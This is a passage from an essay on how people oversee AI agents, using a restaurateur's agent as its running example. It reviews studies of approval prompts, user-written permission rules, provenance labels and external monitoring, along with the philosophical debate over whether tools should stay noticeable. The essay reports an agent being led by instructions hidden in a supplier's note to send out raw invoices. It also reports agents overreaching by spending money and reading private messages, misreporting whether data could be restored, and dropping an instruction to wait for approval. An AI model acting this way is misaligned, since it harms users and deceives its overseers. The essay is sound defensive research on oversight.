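Even a careful reader would sometimes approve a harmful request because the prompt leaves out important information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, but the problem occurred several steps earlier.

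Dana's confirmation would have looked just as innocent. A prompt reading "Send the menu to this customer?" says nothing about two merged records.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
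| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence seems to have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

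Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as they did with the shortest prompt. Each volunteer made only twelve decisions. Dana would see far more prompts, nearly all for harmless requests, and would probably do worse.

### Rules set in advance

Setting rules beforehand should reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and asked about the rest. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow",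 "ask" or "never" for each of four areas: spending, sending, deleting and private information.

The group with rules stopped the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. The adjusted gap between the group with rules and the group that decided on every action was 20.1 percentage points.

People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. They took an average of 129 seconds, including the time spent on the rules, compared with 142 for those who decided on everything, a difference too small to rely on. Yan also added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, so the comparison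 is not fully randomized.

This weakens the criticism that Dana could have told the agent never to confirm a menu without her. In Yan's terms, that instruction is an "ask" rule, and it would have prevented the harm only if she had read the agent's question.

### Uncertainty and answering first

An agent can also make its user think by expressing doubt. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people rely less on a language model's answer when it includes a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Sources helped people reject wrong answers, as did questions that prompted them to reason about the answer. But explanations can make people rely on an answer more. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also reports this, and lists two other remedies that researchers have tried: delaying the AI's advice and having people decide before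 they see it.

Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on decisions with a right and a wrong answer. The remedies fit less well when someone is writing or running a kitchen and wants to work without interruption.

An agent with memory also has to record how sure it was when it made each note. The uncertain step for Dana's agent was the merge, perhaps weeks before it read "no nut allergy", and nothing in that line showed the uncertainty. Without a record of it, an agent can't warn anyone later. Having Dana answer first would work only for customers she remembers, and she keeps a file mainly for those she doesn't.

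### Showing where a note came from

People normally keep track of whether they saw something, worked it out or heard it from someone. Psychologists call this source monitoring. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) say in *Position* that it lets people trace a claim to someone accountable and discount unreliable testimony. Zindulka and colleagues found that it works poorly for text produced with a chatbot. An agent's file could help people keep track of sources with labels such as "Dana dictated this", "inferred from orders" and "copied from a website".

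A label doesn't protect a user who never opens the note, so the agent also has to show the user new notes. A review queue could do this, but it would add more prompts, and Dana might click through them as the testers did. The contrast between single commands and whole plans suggests a short weekly list of important changes, which would include a merged allergy record but not the colour of the napkins.

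If Dana clicks "accept all" without reading, she has not consciously endorsed anything, but the company would have a record that she approved the line about nuts. A badly designed queue could make her look more to blame even though she knows no more than before.

Keeping her own notes apart from the agent's is simpler and needs less of her attention. If the software could add to what she dictated but never rewrite it, it could not change the entry about the boathouse oven while tidying her notes overnight. She would sometimes find two notes that disagree, but she would know which one was hers.

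### Names, logs and permissions

Giving an agent its own name and voice may help stop people from confusing it with its user, but it could also make them trust the agent more. *The Embodied Hijack* cites an experiment with 2,165 people in which adding a synthetic voice to a language model made it seem more human and its information seem more accurate. Another study found that people trusted an autonomous system more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. Dana might therefore see such an agent more clearly as someone else, but also believe it more readily.

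*The Embodied Hijack* recommends a plain model identifier without a personality. The label would help Dana's customers more than Dana, who already knows she has an agent. If the confirmation had ended with "Sent automatically. Dana has not read this message", the customer might have mentioned the allergy again.

A log of an agent's decisions is useful only if the agent can't write the log itself, because its account may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his data. Hossain and colleagues' system records the actions the agent takes and never relies on the agent's description of them.

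In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose credentials that other systems can verify, showing for example who owns an agent and which model it runs on. The agent would have access only to the tools it needs, and a person would have to approve any further access. Suppose Dana had signed a permission to accept delivery charges of up to ten pounds, which she could withdraw at any time. The supplier's system could have checked that permission, and the check would have shown that the agent had no authority to agree to two years of vegetables. Marchal and colleagues warn that such identity records could also be used for surveillance.

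Software outside the agent has to enforce the limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction. Summer Yue's agent, for example, lost her instruction to wait for approval. Enforcement software also makes mistakes. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

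Hossain and colleagues had better results with software that looks at what the agent has already done. It detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps. When the software could also block actions, the share of harmful actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

Export and periods without the agent both address what happens if Dana stops using it. Export does not really separate her from her notes, since being able to take his notebook anywhere is part of why Otto's notebook seems to be his. A few days a month without the agent would separate her from it more, because she would still know her customers well enough to notice a strange entry. This is also the most burdensome feature in the table, and she would probably drop it if her competitors' agents answered within a minute.

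### Wheeler's case for tools that stay noticeable

All of these features interrupt the user to some degree, while designers usually aim for the opposite. They want transparency in use, the state in which a person attends to the task and no longer notices the tool. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, argues that this is the wrong aim for some smart technology:

1. A skilled user stops noticing a tool that works smoothly.
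2. Smart tools sometimes classify things differently from people, in ways that are hard to spot.
3. A user who doesn't notice the tool will often take over its classifications without noticing them either.
4. So designers should keep such tools noticeable in use.

Wheeler supports the first step with experiments in which blind people wore a camera connected to small vibrators on their skin. After some practice, they normally noticed the objects around them rather than the vibrations. For the second step, Wheeler cites a 2013 study of a neural network that had learned to recognise cars. Researchers changed pictures of cars so slightly that people saw no difference, but the network no longer classified them as cars. Dana's agent made a more ordinary mistake of this kind when it treated two people with similar names as one.

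Wheeler thinks smart technology should attract its users' attention without constantly arguing with them or stopping whatever else they are doing. Music works this way, unlike muzak, the bland music that companies once piped into workplaces to keep workers' energy steady, which people were supposed to hear without listening. Spoken directions from a phone are a good model. A driver hears "turn left", can object that the street is closed, and keeps driving.

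If a tool has to be transparent in use to be part of someone's mind, then designing noticeable tools means designing for embedded minds rather than extended ones. That condition is disputed. Wheeler discusses the difficulty that biofeedback devices can make people aware of their own brain activity, yet nobody thinks the brain then stops being part of the mind. The advice to make tools noticeable doesn't depend on the condition, because a user who notices a tool has a better chance of catching its errors, whether or not it is part of their mind.

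The advice applies less well to work the agent does alone. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, distinguishes autonomous AI, which normally operates without a user, from smart machines such as many phone apps. Dana's agent is each of these at different times. It can point out a doubtful ingredient while drafting a menu with her, but when it answers a customer at midnight, it has to decide to wake her before it can raise a concern.

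### Naeem and Hauser's reply

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, think Wheeler gives up too much. Their main example is EarSpeak, an imaginary device that tells blind people through an earpiece what is in front of them. After a year, a user called Saira no longer focuses on the voice and is simply aware of a door ahead. They give three reasons why this need not make her gullible.

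People rarely stop noticing a bad tool. An early version of EarSpeak failed to mention doors, and one user, Amna, kept walking into them, which reminded her that she was wearing it. Amna might also learn to trust what the device says without taking its silence to mean that there is no door, which would let her use it reliably despite its omissions.

People can also examine a tool they normally don't notice. If Saira is a computer engineer, she can study EarSpeak's code and find out why it has begun to miss tables.

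Naeem and Hauser's most important reason is that a failure can bring the tool back to the user's attention. Saira, for example, knows there is a table in her kitchen, so when EarSpeak doesn't mention it, she realises something is wrong. Naeem and Hauser call a way of forming beliefs "epistemically integrated" if it is reliable and the person would notice if it became unreliable. A user can reach this state by learning how the tool works, or more slowly by using it so much that its errors clash with other things they believe.

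They therefore recommend that a device show how confident it is, and that it fail conspicuously instead of carrying on with its best guess. Experts should be the ones to use expert systems, because they know enough to object. A cardiologist's years of training, for example, would make her suspicious if a surgical AI told her to cut an important vein. An AI that makes many subtle errors should stay noticeable in use, which is close to what Wheeler wanted.

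By their own standard, then, Dana's agent should be noticeable when it handles allergies. Even if she had read the line "No nut allergy", it would not have struck her as odd, because it is true of most customers. She also couldn't have noticed that it conflicted with something she hadn't read.

Naeem and Hauser argue that long use can make a person more sensitive to failure, but Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. The experiment doesn't refute their account, because the testers had seen a long run of harmless prompts, not a series of errors to learn from. But it does suggest that users learn very little about what failure looks like from a tool that almost never fails.

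### Good integration

Andy Clark would start from integration rather than separation. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he says that recognising how naturally people build hybrid thinking systems should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, people have normally lived with such systems, so it makes sense to work on how well their parts fit together. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Clark and two co-authors write that the best additions to a mind must join the "cognitive party" without constantly having to show identification at the door.

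Gutoreva and colleagues go further and argue that AI should count as part of the user's self, and that safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which person and system constrain each other. People would still set the goals and make the value judgements, while the AI would do the large-scale pattern-finding. They fear what they call unstructured delegation, in which the system takes over judgement as well and nobody plans what the person should still do. This fairly describes how Dana came to stop checking allergies.

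Yet the safeguards they recommend include justifications, signs of uncertainty and a range of sources, and someone who favours separation would choose much the same features. Dana would need the same label showing where a note came from whether she wants it because the note is someone else's claim or because she is careful about what she lets into her own mind.

The two aims differ more over outside control. Gutoreva and colleagues say that constraining an external system cannot achieve safety. But Anthropic's automated check was such a constraint, and it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The agent also carried out far fewer harmful actions with Hossain and colleagues' blocking software than without it. Gutoreva and colleagues could answer that these trials counted dangerous actions, while they also worry about slow changes in how people think, which no such software would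 catch. That may be true, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't test co-regulation against anything.

For Dana, the right amount of separation probably depends on the stakes. She can let the agent remember the napkins without interrupting her. For allergies, she needs to see the customer's own words, which is worth a half-minute interruption.

### Users who depend on the agent

Most of the features above assume that the user has something else to check against. Dana could still learn her customers' allergies if she had to, but Otto's notebook, according to *Enacting Media*, takes over a function that a healthy brain would perform.

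Suppose Otto used an agent instead of his notebook. If it made him say where the museum is before showing him the address, it would remind him several times a day that he is ill. A confirmation step would require him to compare the note with a memory he doesn't have. A week without the agent might keep Dana in practice, but it would leave Otto unable to find his way around.

Saira can judge EarSpeak's reports well, but she would find it harder to cross a room if the device kept drawing attention to itself. A device like Riku's helmet, which reads other people's emotions for him, raises the same problem because he needs its help during a conversation. For both of them, a tool they can use without noticing it may be what makes ordinary life possible, and forcing them to notice it would harm them even if it prevented some errors.

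Otto also has more to lose from a wrong note. Naeem and Hauser's answer to Wheeler depends on the user having background knowledge that conflicts with the error, and Otto's illness is taking that knowledge away. He needs an agent that fits closely into his life, but he is also less able than other users to notice when it goes wrong.

Software or another person would then have to do the checking. The software could be designed never to rewrite anything Otto had dictated, and a relative could go through the review queue once a week. Otto would lose some privacy, since the relative would be reading what he uses as his memory. He could choose the relative early in his illness, while he can still judge whom to trust, and decide which notes they may read and which they may change.
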